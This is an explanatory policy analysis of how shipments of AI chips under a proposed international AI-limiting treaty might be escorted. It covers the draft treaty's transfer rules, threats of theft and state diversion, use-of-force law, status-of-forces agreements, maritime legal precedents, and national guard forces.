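# Choosing Escorts for Treaty-Controlled AI Chip Shipments

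## What would be shipped, and what is an escort for?

An escort is a group of people who travel with a cargo to defend it, to watch it, or both. Banks use escorts for cash, and governments use them for nuclear material. AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, may one day need them too. Some researchers who fear the consequences of very advanced AI want states to agree to limit AI training. Training at the largest scale takes thousands of these chips, so such plans start with the hardware. Each state would declare its chips, open them to inspectors, and gather many of them into a small number of monitored facilities, a step called consolidation. Treaty-controlled chips are those covered by such an agreement, which their owners would have to declare and could move only with permission.

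Who should escort the shipments is an open question. The escorts could be police or soldiers from the host state (the state whose territory the shipment is in at the time), a mixed crew from rival states, people from a neutral country, staff from an international agency, or a private security company. The choice would affect what the host state objects to, what rules on force the escorts follow, and how the chips could be stolen.

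No agreement of this kind exists. The AI dialogue that the United States and China opened in autumn 2026 covers shared risks, testing models before release and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the dialogue to reach comprehensive AI governance. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report on the two presidents' November meeting in Shenzhen, records an understanding about human involvement in military decisions but no agreed limit on chips. Washington tightened its own restrictions on China's access to chips that same week.

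### Why a treaty would move chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, has published a draft agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the fifteen articles of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt work towards AI capable of destroying humanity. They offer the text as an example, call its numbers best guesses, and concede that the political will for it is missing.

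Article V requires each state, within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, to consolidate every "covered chip cluster" into facilities it has declared to the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), which coordinates monitoring. A covered cluster is any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity, or the matching amount of memory. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Sixteen H100s make a cluster about the size of one at a well-funded university laboratory, according to a footnote in MIRI's *Summary* of the draft.

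Consolidating chips at a few known sites makes them easier to inspect than leaving them where they are, and easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing until they know where it is, and they can cover only a limited number of sites. Scher and colleagues think security features inside the chips could eventually make remote monitoring reliable, but they expect development to take another two to five years, plus time to retrofit old chips or produce new ones. Until then, they see consolidation as the only feasible alternative to destroying the world's stock of chips.

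Most chips would still stay where they are. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally remain in place and in private hands if their owners accept monitoring and the buildings can take the security equipment. Clusters below 1,000 have to move, and their owners would keep using them over a network. For clusters between those sizes, the draft has no clear rule beyond a general duty to relocate chips from sites that are too hard to secure or monitor. Since relatively few facilities hold the vast majority of AI chips, consolidation would probably mean many trips with fairly small loads, which would be awkward to staff with escorts.

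The draft also contains two timetables. Article V allows 120 days for everything, but an appendix sets out a slower plan. Under that plan, authorities begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, while the smallest covered clusters take up to two years. Scher and colleagues add that the receiving facilities may first have to build more space. Escort planners would have to prepare both for shipments concentrated in four months and for shipments spread over two years.

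Other shipments would follow. Article VI requires new chips to be monitored from the factory until they are installed in a declared cluster. Broken chips count as working ones until the CTB has arranged for their destruction to be certified, so they may have to travel under the same rules. The hardest case is withdrawal under Article XV, because any shipment would start in a country whose government had just decided to leave the agreement. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either send all its covered clusters abroad to a place that the coalition's Executive Council approves or make them permanently inoperable.

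### Observers, but no guards

A state must give the CTB at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer, domestic or international, and the CTB must approve the transfer before anything moves. Inspectors must have the chance to observe. If the chips cross a border, the sending and receiving states settle routing, custody and receipt with the CTB. Foreign monitors may accompany the domestic authorities during transfers and are entitled to timely access to transport hubs. The CTB may also demand chain-of-custody records, which show who held the chips at each stage.

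In an emergency, a state that moves chips for reasons of safety or security need only notify the CTB and the Executive Council as soon as practicable. The CTB verifies afterwards that the transfer went as reported. Some such exception is unavoidable, since a data centre can flood or catch fire, but it also gives a dishonest host a way to move chips without foreign observers present.

Article V does not specify who drives, who carries weapons, or what anyone may do if armed men stop the lorry. Only the sender and the receiver have to coordinate, so a state that the shipment merely crosses has no role. It is also unclear whether the shipment is lawful. More than 16 chips on one lorry seem to form a covered cluster under the draft's definition, and covered clusters have to be in declared facilities, so the shipment is lawful only if the transfer rules count as an implied exception.

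The other articles do not fill the gap. Article III creates an Executive Council and the CTB. The Council consists at first of the United States and China and makes its proactive decisions by consensus. The CTB has seven divisions, for tasks such as chip tracking, research controls and legal compliance, and none of them is a guard force. Its Director-General could create another division, but either member of the Council could veto the decision. The appendix comes closer in one passage, which sends domestic and international personnel to major data centres on the first day "to prevent any chips being smuggled out". That is a guard's task, but it covers chips at data centres, not in transit, and the passage gives the personnel no power to use force. The appendix also has international inspectors accompany all "major" transfers "to ensure accounting", but does not define "major".

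Article XII of the draft, on Protective Actions, does allow force. If there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, another party may seize, sabotage or militarily strike chip clusters, normally as a last resort and subject to later review by the Council. These are powers for states to use against one another, so they give a lorry crew no authority to defend its cargo. The coalition could even regard the cargo as a lawful target if a party had credible evidence that the chips were going to a secret project.

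### Guard and witness

An escort can be a guard or a witness. A guard is there to stop others from taking the cargo, by force if the rules permit it. A witness observes what happens to the cargo and reports it, but has no power to intervene. The foreign inspectors in the MIRI draft are witnesses. The domestic authorities they accompany would presumably guard the shipment, if anyone does, although the draft does not explicitly assign them that duty.

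Guarding a shipment and witnessing it call for different people. Guards need weapons, enough people, radio contact with reinforcements and, if they are foreign, the host's consent to all of that. Witnesses need a list of serial numbers and a way of reporting that the host cannot block. They must be present when workers load and unload the crates, and keep the load in sight in between. Two unarmed technicians could do the witnessing, but they could not defend the convoy.

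The effect of a witness's report depends on how others respond to it. Under Article XI, a state with a complaint notifies the state concerned, which has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to clarify. The complaint can then go to the Executive Council. Because the Council decides by consensus, a finding against the United States or China seems to need the accused state's vote. The other side could still respond alone, with sanctions or under Article XII. So a witness deters a great power to the extent that a rival government believes the report and is ready to act on it.

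### A reference shipment of 1,000 chips

The escorts are easier to compare using a fixed example, a shipment of 1,000 H100s. This is at the upper end of the sizes that the draft would require to be moved. Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each, so the shipment is worth about $31 million. In servers of eight chips, a common format, it fills 125 machines. The draft contains no hardware weights. Assuming a crated server weighs 100 to 200 kilograms, the servers weigh 12.5 to 25 tonnes in total and fill one or two heavy lorries. Racks and cabling would add to this.

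The treaty controls these chips because of what they could compute. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. Its estimates assume that the chips run at half their peak speed in a low-precision format, or about 989 trillion operations per second per chip. At that speed, a thousand chips would reach the limit in about a million seconds, or 11.7 days, and sixteen chips would take two years. The times below come from Scher and colleagues, and the values are calculated from their price.

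| H100-equivalents | Value at the 2025 price | Days to 10^24 operations | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | $0.5 million | 730.7 | May stay outside monitored facilities |
| 100 | $3.1 million | 116.9 | Must move |
| 1,000 | $31 million | 11.7 | Upper edge of what must move |
| 10,000 | $313 million | 1.2 | Can usually stay in place |

The 11.7 days are a minimum. Whoever took the chips would first have to install and connect them and find 700 kilowatts of electricity for the chips alone, plus more for cooling, without attracting attention. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the limit of 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues set that limit below the level at which they expect danger from current algorithms. Losing one reference shipment would therefore be a serious breach but not a catastrophe in itself. Repeated losses would be worse, as would the suspicion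 that they were deliberate, because the draft depends on each great power's confidence that the other has declared everything. Even so, the dispute procedure looks slow, since a cluster that was already working would get more than 40 per cent of the way to the limit during the host's five days for clarification.

### Four ways to lose it

The threat most people picture is robbery by outsiders, in which criminals or an armed group learn the route, stop the lorries and take some or all of the crates. A witness can do little during the robbery, though a good description and a list of serial numbers may help the police later. Preventing robbery is a job for guards, and the host government normally shares that aim with the treaty's other parties, because no government wants armed gangs on its roads.

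Open seizure by the host is a different problem. Soldiers or customs officers stop the shipment on their government's orders, perhaps with a court document, and the government says publicly that it is keeping the chips. No foreign crew of realistic size could win a fight with a state on that state's territory. An escort can make the seizure impossible to deny, and can make it riskier, since the host would have to detain or push aside other countries' citizens to get at the cargo. Whether that deters the host depends on how much it wants the chips and how much it has already decided to risk.

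The host may also prefer to take chips without admitting it. Concealed diversion could start before departure, with 1,000 chips on the declaration and 976 in the crates. It could happen at an overnight stop, where someone swaps a crate for one full of dead or older chips, or on arrival, where clerks record missing units as damaged. The draft partly addresses this last method by treating broken chips as functional. Three servers hold 24 chips, which is only 2.4 per cent of the load but enough for a covered cluster. Alone, they would need about 16 months to reach the training limit. The same loss from 42 shipments would yield a hidden cluster of about 1,000 chips. Adding armed guards would not prevent this, and guards who work for the host may move the crate themselves. A witness can help by counting the chips at both ends and keeping the load in sight in between.

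The escort itself could also divert the chips. Its members know the route, the timetable and the contents, and at night they may be the only people near the crates. They could also sell the timetable to a gang instead of stealing the chips themselves. A rival state could order its crew to help with a theft, and members of a hired crew could do so to pay off debts. The draft offers one modest remedy in its whistleblower rules, which protect officials and contractors who report concealed chips. A crew member who informed on colleagues would therefore have a claim to protection and even asylum.

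Concealed diversion by the host is probably the most damaging of these for a treaty. Stolen chips may end up scattered among buyers who want them for ordinary work, but a government that hides chips has the electricity, engineers and motive to build a secret cluster, and the other parties may not learn of the loss for months. Choosing an escort is difficult because guarding against one threat can increase another. A crew strong enough to beat off robbers is also well placed to steal the chips, and the force that knows the roads best belongs to the state with the most opportunity to cheat.

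### How chips differ from nuclear and chemical cargo

Most experience with escorts for sensitive cargo comes from nuclear material, weapons and toxic chemicals, which differ from chips in several ways. Chips are harmless to handle, so a thief needs no protective equipment, and they give off no radiation that an alarm at a customs post could detect. A host welcomes outside specialists on a nuclear transport because the cargo is dangerous, but that reason for admitting them does not apply to chips.

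AI chips are also easy to split up. Under the 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at factory gates could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a relevant missile. That worked because missiles are big, whereas three servers fit in a delivery van and a bare chip fits in a bag. Article V does not require sets of 16 or fewer chips to be kept in monitored facilities, so a stolen set of that size looks much like a lawful one.

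Chips are easier to control than bulk material in one respect, because they can be counted one by one. Powders and liquids have to be measured, and a patient thief can take small amounts that fall within the measurement error. The register in Article V must list serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, so a witness can match each chip against the list. A matching label doesn't prove that the chip is the one listed, because a state that controls the workshop can move labels. Scher and colleagues also doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined government.

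Scher and colleagues say chips typically have a working life of only a few years, so a hidden stock loses much of its value, unlike a hidden stock of plutonium. As a last resort, a crew about to lose the cargo could also destroy it without poisoning people nearby, which is hardly possible with nerve agent. But the draft forbids destroying chips without oversight, so an escort could do this only under a rule written in advance.

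The remaining difference is that stolen AI chips are easier to sell than stolen plutonium. Plutonium has few possible buyers, most of them under surveillance, while ordinary companies want AI chips and smugglers already trade in them. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and one million H100s have probably reached China in violation of American export controls. At their price that is between $3 billion and $31 billion of hardware, or 100 to 1,000 reference shipments. They give no calculation for the estimate, and the range is wide, but even the low end means that networks for moving and reselling these chips exist.

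It is harder to judge how far that demand would carry over to a treaty. AsiaOne reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had placed few orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it may buy under licence, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. Buyers can also rent computing power abroad instead of importing hardware, though the US government moved to restrict this in the same month. Consolidation would increase demand, because with large clusters under inspection everywhere, an unmonitored chip would have a value that no chip has today. Lorries carrying chips between monitored buildings would be one of the few places to get one.

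## What gives an escort the right to use force?

On land, the right to use force belongs to the state that governs the territory, and its police and soldiers get their powers from its domestic law. A foreign guard has none of these powers by default, and a chip treaty would give him some only if the host state had agreed to it. He may still defend his own life, like anyone else, but usually not with a gun he has no permission to carry. Foreign troops who enter without the host's consent have no right to be there, even to protect a shipment, and the government that sent them has probably breached the UN Charter's ban on the use of force.

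China's firearms law illustrates the paperwork behind consent. The Ministry of Public Security's guide to permits for carrying guns and ammunition into and out of the country, *非外交、体育人员携带枪支（弹药）入、出境许可服务指南* (2017), sets out the procedure. Foreign diplomats need prior approval from the Foreign Ministry, and visiting sports shooters need it from the sports authority. Everyone else, including bodyguards, applies to the Ministry of Public Security. Applicants must be adults with no criminal record and have their employer's approval, but there is no cap on numbers. The permit allows a weapon to cross the border but does not determine when its owner may fire it.

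### What a status agreement has to settle

Governments that admit foreign troops usually sign a status agreement, which determines whose laws and courts the troops are subject to. The best-known example is the one NATO members signed in 1951 for troops stationed in one another's countries. It is a useful model for a chip convoy, although it was designed for allies and the parties to a chip treaty may well be rivals.

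Foreign escorts first need permission to enter the host country. Under the NATO agreement, soldiers cross the border on a military identity card and a movement order, without a visa. A chip treaty would more likely use a list of names, and the host would want to strike off people it distrusted. If the host had no deadline for doing this, it could delay any shipment without openly refusing it. With only 14 days' notice of a transfer, a month-long visa procedure could make the foreign crew miss the shipment.

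NATO troops may carry arms when their orders allow it. A host country would want more detailed rules for chip guards, including the type and number of weapons, who keeps them overnight, and whether guards may load them in a town. The host's permission can matter even for a single shot, since a 2016 US Department of Defense directive forbids department personnel to fire warning shots abroad unless host law and the status agreement allow it.

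Criminal jurisdiction is a state's power to put someone on trial. NATO's members share it. The sending state has first claim when an offence arises from official duty or harms only its own people or property, and the host has first claim in most other cases. A guard who shoots a motorist at a junction will say that he was on duty, and his government will probably back him, so the agreement should name who decides the point. Immunity is different: it stops a court from trying a person over whom it would otherwise have jurisdiction. The sending state can usually waive it. (UN personnel have immunities of their own under separate treaties.)

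The parties also have to agree who gives orders in an emergency. If robbers attack, the host's police will eventually arrive, and they and the foreign guards may never have trained together. Putting the senior host officer in charge would work for a robbery, a fire or a crash, but if the host tried to seize the shipment, that officer could order the foreign guards to put down their weapons and hand over the crates. The agreement could limit the host's command to getting people out of danger, and require the foreign crew leader's signature for any change of route or custody. To seize the crates, the host would then have to break a written promise in front of the foreign crew.

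### Whose law applies on each leg

A shipment that crosses a border by sea or air comes under several sets of laws along the way. The table leaves out warships and military aircraft, which have special rules. A ship's flag state is the country where it is registered.

| Leg | Whose law governs | What a foreign armed escort needs |
|---|---|---|
| Road or railway | The host state's | Host consent and, in practice, a status agreement |
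| Port | The port state's, alongside the flag state's on board | The port state's permission for the weapons |
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | The coastal state's, alongside the flag state's on board | A passage that does not threaten the coastal state, and any weapons permit its law requires |
| High seas | The flag state's | The flag state's authority |
| Airspace over land or territorial sea | That of the state below, alongside the state of registration's on board | Permission from both states for the weapons |
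| Airspace over the high seas | The state of registration's | That state's authority |

In port, local officials can search a merchant ship, arrest people on it or hold it under a court order. In the territorial sea, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the ship a right of innocent passage, so it may cross as long as it does not harm the coastal state's peace or security. The convention discourages arrests on a ship that is only passing through, unless the crime affects the coastal state or disturbs its peace. This provision would be unlikely to protect guards who had shot a local fisherman. Beyond 12 miles, the flag state normally has sole authority over the ship. The coastal state keeps rights over fish and minerals up to 200 miles out, but other states' ships are free to navigate there.

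The reference shipment would fit in one large freight aircraft, which could fly around some of these borders. But states have the same sovereignty over their airspace as over their land. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, foreign police and military aircraft need special permission to enter a state's airspace, and so does any aircraft carrying munitions of war. An emergency landing would put the crates and the guards' rifles in a state that may not have agreed to receive either.

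A host state's consent applies only within its borders, and a transit state may not have agreed to anything. When a lorry enters the transit state, the host's permission to carry weapons and its status agreement no longer apply, and the transit state's law governs when a guard may shoot. The crew could lock its guns in a sealed box, or the transit state could sign its own agreement in advance. Changing crews at the border seems simpler but would create an opportunity to swap a crate, because the lorries would stop at a predictable place while neither crew was fully responsible for them. Unarmed witnesses could cross more easily and should stay with the load throughout.

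### Two disputes at sea

On 15 February 2012, Italian marines guarding the *Enrica Lexie*, an Italian-flagged oil tanker, fired on a fishing boat, the *St Antony*, and killed two Indian fishermen. Volterra Fietta's *An UNCLOS Annex VII Tribunal Upheld The Immunity Of The Italian Marines* (2020) puts the tanker about 20.5 nautical miles off India, which is outside the territorial sea. Italy said the marines had thought the fishermen were pirates. India brought the tanker into port at Kochi, held it until May and opened criminal proceedings against two marines, Massimiliano Latorre and Salvatore Girone.

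Five arbitrators heard the dispute, and their decisions appear in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The “Enrica Lexie” Incident* (2020). Italy claimed that India had lured the tanker into Indian waters by a ruse and had infringed Italy's exclusive authority over the ship. The tribunal unanimously rejected both claims. It also found that the shooting was not covered by the rule that only the flag state or the accused's own state may prosecute collisions and other incidents of navigation. The case note *In re Arbitration Between the Italian Republic and the Republic of India* explains that both countries therefore had jurisdiction.

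Italy nevertheless won on immunity. By three votes to two, the tribunal held that the marines were immune for what they had done as state officials and that India had to end its criminal case. The majority took note of Italy's promise to resume its own criminal investigation. One dissenting arbitrator agreed with nearly everything in the award except the marines' immunity.

Although the marines had immunity, the tribunal found unanimously that Italy had interfered with the fishing boat's freedom of navigation and owed India compensation for the deaths, physical harm, property damage and moral harm suffered by the crew. It left the two governments to agree on a sum. The award came more than eight years after the shooting, and the proceedings closed by agreement only in October 2021, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The 'Enrica Lexie' Incident (Italy v. India)*.

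A government that lends guards to a chip shipment should expect the same division, in which its courts may get to try the guard but it will probably have to pay for his mistakes. Private guards would have a weaker claim to immunity, since they are not normally state officials. The sending state would also find it harder to claim immunity for a killing on a road than for one at sea. The marines had fired outside India's territory, and lawyers disagree about whether immunity covers a foreign official who kills someone inside the host state. A status agreement would settle that question.

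The other dispute concerned a warship, the Argentine navy frigate *ARA Libertad*. Ghana had agreed in writing to let it visit the port of Tema from 1 to 4 October 2012. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) recounts in *Tribunal Orders Release of Argentine Frigate “ARA Libertad”* (2012) that the Ghanaian authorities then stopped the ship from leaving because of a decision by the High Court in Accra. A creditor had brought the case over unpaid Argentine debt. On 7 November, port officials tried to board the ship and move it to another berth by force.

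Ghana argued that the Convention on the Law of the Sea did not cover a warship's immunity in port, and that Argentina could free the frigate by paying security. In *The "ARA Libertad" Case* (2012), the tribunal pointed out that a warship has immunity under general international law even in port, which Ghana did not dispute. On 15 December, when the frigate was already ten weeks late, the tribunal unanimously ordered Ghana to release it without conditions and let it take on supplies. The order was provisional and did not decide the merits.

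Chips would have stronger legal protection from seizure in port on a naval vessel than on a merchant ship guarded by marines, because a warship is immune from the port state's jurisdiction. To count as a warship, a vessel must belong to the armed forces, bear their markings and have a commissioned officer in command of a crew under military discipline, so a chartered freighter with a few soldiers on board does not qualify. But a warship's immunity would also keep the port state's inspectors off the ship, and a rival's witnesses could board only with the commander's permission, which would make it easier for the navy to divert the chips.

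Ghana's case also shows a weakness in host consent, because one branch of government held a ship that another had admitted. Chips have owners, creditors and insurers, any of whom might go to court to stop a shipment. A host that signed a status agreement would therefore need to make it binding on its own judges, which in many countries means passing a law.

### Life, cargo and mandate

The arbitrators in the *Enrica Lexie* case did not decide whether the marines had been right to fire. Rules for the use of force usually start with defence of life. If robbers point rifles at the crew, the guards may shoot almost anywhere, subject to local rules on necessity and proportion. Using force to protect cargo is harder to justify when the thieves threaten nobody.

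UN peacekeepers may use force in defence of their mandate as well as themselves. A mandate is the task that a treaty or the UN Security Council gives an escort, such as delivering the load or keeping an inspector within sight of the crates. Suppose that local officials park a bus across the road and refuse to let the inspector near the lorry. Nobody is in danger and nobody has taken a chip, so any right to clear the road by force would have to come from the mandate. A host might agree in advance to let guards tow the bus, but it is unlikely to agree to let them shoot the driver.

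The usual international standard for police is the United Nations' *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms* (1990). The principles began as guidance for governments, but the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that many of their key norms are now widely regarded as binding law. They also apply to soldiers who exercise police powers. It is less clear whether they cover a convoy guard with no power of arrest, though a court judging a shooting would probably start from them.

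Principle 9 lets an officer use a firearm against a person in self-defence or defence of others when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury. An officer may also fire to prevent a particularly serious crime "involving grave threat to life", or to arrest a person who presents such a danger or prevent their escape. Protecting property is not one of the permitted grounds. In every case, less extreme means must be insufficient, and intentional killing is lawful only when strictly unavoidable to protect life.

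Stolen chips would cause harm only after the thieves had trained a model and then misused it or lost control of it. A supporter of the treaty could reply that the wording on a grave threat to life doesn't limit how far off the harm can be. If superintelligence would kill everyone, stealing the hardware to build it is among the gravest possible crimes. That argument has some weight for a very large theft bound for a known secret project, but it fails for 24 chips in a van, because the authorities would have many chances to intervene before anyone was in danger.

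American law is more permissive for nuclear cargo. Section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act provides for armed guards at the Department of Energy, and a regulation sets out when they may use deadly force. In FindLaw's copy, current to January 2025, guards may use it to prevent the theft of a nuclear weapon or special nuclear material, such as plutonium, from a shipment, or to stop the thief from escaping. For material, the shipment must contain at least a "Category II" quantity, or the guard must reasonably believe that it does. Guards must first try lesser means, unless those cannot reasonably work, and they may never fire warning shots.

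In a footnote to the regulation, the department brings this rule under the ordinary defence of life by classing such thefts as a significant threat of death or serious injury. The guard therefore doesn't have to show that the thief was about to hurt anyone. That is easier to accept for plutonium, which can kill through a bomb or as a contaminant, than it would be for a crate of electronics.

A chip coalition could write a similar footnote, but American practice gives it little support. FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.1047.2 Scope* says the Energy Department's guards also protect classified matter and related property, but the theft of either is not among the grounds for deadly force. eCFR's *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (1991) allows guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the national emergency oil stock, to use deadly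 force only to protect people. eCFR's *Use of deadly force* requires NASA's guards, who protect expensive and sensitive hardware, to believe that someone poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury before they use it.

The closest precedent for chips is a US Army rule in *Use of Force by Personnel Engaged in Law Enforcement and Security Duties* (Chanrobles copy). It allows deadly force to protect property that a commander has designated as vital to national security. The commander may designate property only if its loss would seriously harm national security or an essential defence mission. A large chip shipment might meet that test. But the commander may have to narrow the rule to comply with local law or an international agreement, so it would not help American guards much abroad.

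Being unable to shoot to protect cargo may not matter much in a robbery. People who stop a guarded lorry usually bring weapons, and once they threaten the crew, the guards can fire in self-defence. The limit matters more when thieves avoid a confrontation. The DoD directive forbids its personnel to shoot solely to disable a moving vehicle that threatens nobody, so they could not fire just to stop a van driving off with three servers. They could still block the exit, give chase or use lesser force to hold the driver. A locked container, a hidden tracker and a second car would help more against this kind of theft than another rifle.

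### Why a host might still refuse

A host might not want foreign guards at all, even with clear rules on shooting. A government's domestic opponents can easily criticize it for allowing armed foreigners on its soil, and even more easily if those foreigners have immunity. For about a century, until the 1940s, treaties exempted many foreigners in China from Chinese courts. Even a limited clause shielding American guards from Chinese courts would remind people of that history. Keeping foreign personnel unarmed would meet much of this objection, but the host would then have to do all the guarding.

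Hosts also worry about spying along the route. A crew that travels several hundred kilometres by road sees bridges, power lines and military bases, and learns how fast the police respond to a call. Its phones and trackers can record all of this. The host can choose the route and inspect the equipment, but if it controls every channel a witness uses to report, it can also block the reports. A possible compromise is a device, examined by both sides, that sends only the time, the lorry's position and the state of the seals. The device would still reveal the route, but the treaty's monitors need to know that anyway.

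Another concern is that servers may contain drives holding customers' data or a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make the model work. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification as a drawback of their proposal. Much of this risk is avoidable during transport, because technicians can remove or wipe the drives before loading, and witnesses can read serial numbers while the host's staff watch. Chip designs are harder to copy, since a spy would need time alone with a chip and probably a laboratory. The risk is more serious for a new domestic design than for an Nvidia product that a rival can already buy.

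A government may also worry that letting foreigners guard chips will set a precedent for letting them guard factories, ports or the next sensitive technology. The Security Council addressed a similar fear in 2008, when it let foreign navies pursue pirates into Somali waters. It acted with the Somali government's consent, and stated in Resolution 1816 that the permission applied only to Somalia and did not establish customary law. A chip treaty could copy that clause to limit the legal precedent, though diplomats could still cite the case in later negotiations.

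### What the Security Council can impose

If a host refuses consent, the Security Council can in principle still put foreign guards on its roads. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then impose sanctions or authorise force, and the Charter's protection of domestic affairs does not prevent this. A resolution can therefore replace host consent and oblige a transit state to let a convoy through. Because duties under the Charter prevail over other treaties, the transit state could not refuse by citing an older agreement with a neighbour.

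The UN Security Council could not give guards unlimited permission to use force. It cannot override the few rules that bind every state without exception, such as the bans on torture and genocide. Most human rights law also still applies. In *Al-Jedda* (2011), a case about detention in Iraq, the European Court of Human Rights presumed that the Council does not intend states to breach human rights unless it says so clearly. The Council usually authorizes force by permitting "all necessary means", and that wording would not obviously let a guard shoot an unarmed thief. The Council also cannot order a state to supply the guards. The UN Charter provides for agreements in which states would make troops available to the Council, but no state has concluded one, so the Council depends on states that volunteer.

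A Security Council mandate needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. A member accused of breaking the chip treaty could vote on its own case, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. The Council therefore cannot impose guards on the United States or China. It could impose them on a smaller state that tried to hold a passing shipment to ransom, if no permanent member chose to protect that state. A veto can also keep guards in place after the host wants them gone, because ending a mandate with no expiry date takes a new resolution. A host with any bargaining power would therefore insist on an expiry date.

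## Should the host state's own forces guard the shipment?

The simplest arrangement is for the host state to guard the chips itself. Its police already have the power to stop a car, arrest the driver and, within limits, shoot. They don't need a status agreement or special permits for their rifles. They know the roads, and if a gang attacks, they can call for help from the nearest station, whose officers use the same radios and follow the same orders. The government also doesn't have to justify the presence of foreign troops to its public.

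The host also has more guards available. The United States has more than 700,000 state and local police officers to spread over all the small loads, while the CTB would start with no guards. Responsibility is also clearer when only the host's officers guard a lorry. If a crate disappears, the host has to answer for it, whereas two governments that shared the job could each accuse the other. The case for host guards is weaker where the police are corrupt or an armed group controls part of the route, which is more likely in a transit state than in the United States or China.

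### American and Chinese guards

Among American forces, the Office of Secure Transportation, part of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, has the most practice at this work. Its agents drive nuclear weapons and material between government sites and may make arrests. But their powers come from the Atomic Energy Act, and their permission to shoot fleeing thieves covers plutonium and similar materials, not electronics. Congress would have to extend that law or choose another force, such as the US Marshals, who can make arrests for any federal crime. State police could handle short trips, but their authority generally ends at the state line. A lorry going from Massachusetts to Texas would change escorts several times, and someone could swap a crate at each change.

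Soldiers are harder to use because the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to enforce the law, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. Troops could probably guard the military's own chips, because commanders may protect military property, but searching a civilian's van for stolen servers is law enforcement. The Act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. Congress could also write an exception into the law that implements the treaty, as it did for nuclear material. In an emergency, the attorney general can ask the military to help enforce the ban on unauthorized dealings in nuclear material, and soldiers may then search and arrest people.

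China divides the work between two forces. The civil police, under the Ministry of Public Security, stop vehicles, investigate crimes and detain suspects. The People's Armed Police is a paramilitary force that guards important sites, and under a 2020 law its tasks include helping the central bank and defence companies escort shipments. Its members can hold someone they catch committing a crime, but must hand the suspect over to the police or another competent authority. Since 2018 the force has answered to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, so a local government can only request its help. A chip convoy would probably have guards from the People's Armed Police, with civil police clearing the road and dealing with any suspects.

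Chinese regulations from 1996 let police use weapons against an armed robbery of property, or a violent attack on something the state has told them to guard, normally after a warning has failed. These rules permit more than the UN's Basic Principles, which require a threat to life. A foreign guard would be unlikely to get the same permission.

These laws would only slightly restrain a host government that decided to keep the chips. If Congress had made the treaty part of American law, an American guard could refuse an order to divert a crate because the order was unlawful, and might take the matter to a court or a newspaper. A Chinese guard would have much less protection. But either government could pick guards it trusted to keep quiet.

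### Guards who answer to the suspect

Host guards can protect the shipment from thieves, but they cannot be expected to protect it from their own government. If a minister wants three servers taken off a lorry, the guards will probably help. They can also stage a robbery, in which masked men take a few crates, the guards fire into the air and the government promises an investigation. A foreign witness might be unable to tell this from a real robbery.

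Adding more host guards would help little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose robbers would take one reference shipment in 200 without guards and one in 2,000 with host forces guarding them. Over 400 shipments, the guards would save about 1,800 chips. If the host kept three servers from each shipment, it would gain 9,600 chips, and doubling the guard would not reduce that number.

A treaty could remove the benefit of a staged robbery by holding the host responsible for every missing chip, whoever took it. The host would then have to find the chips or give up an equal number from its declared stock. This would be hard on a government that really had lost a shipment to criminals, but the host chooses the guards and the route, so it is best placed to prevent the loss.

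### The trucks at Fallujah

In June 1991, international inspectors in Iraq watched Iraqi soldiers drive away the calutrons they had come to find, large machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the ceasefire terms required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. The inspectors came from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material worldwide, and the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council had created to disarm Iraq.

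Iraqi soldiers had already obstructed the UN inspection team on 23 and 25 June. Early on 28 June they refused to let it into a military site at Fallujah. According to Rolf Ekeus, who headed UNSCOM, the inspectors saw and photographed trucks there loaded with the material they wanted to inspect (*U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad*, 1991). American officials suspected that Iraq had moved the material there from another site. The acting chief inspector, David Kay, asked the Iraqis to keep all vehicles and equipment where they were. The soldiers ignored him and fired into the air as the team tried to photograph loaded vehicles leaving, according to the Security Council's statement that day, quoted in the UN film archive entry *Security Council*.

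The team had a Security Council mandate and an agreement with Iraq on its members' immunities, in force since 14 May. The inspectors got both still photographs and film despite the shooting, according to a US State Department spokeswoman quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1991), but they had no means of stopping the trucks. Pistols would hardly have helped against an army on its own base, and could have got somebody killed.

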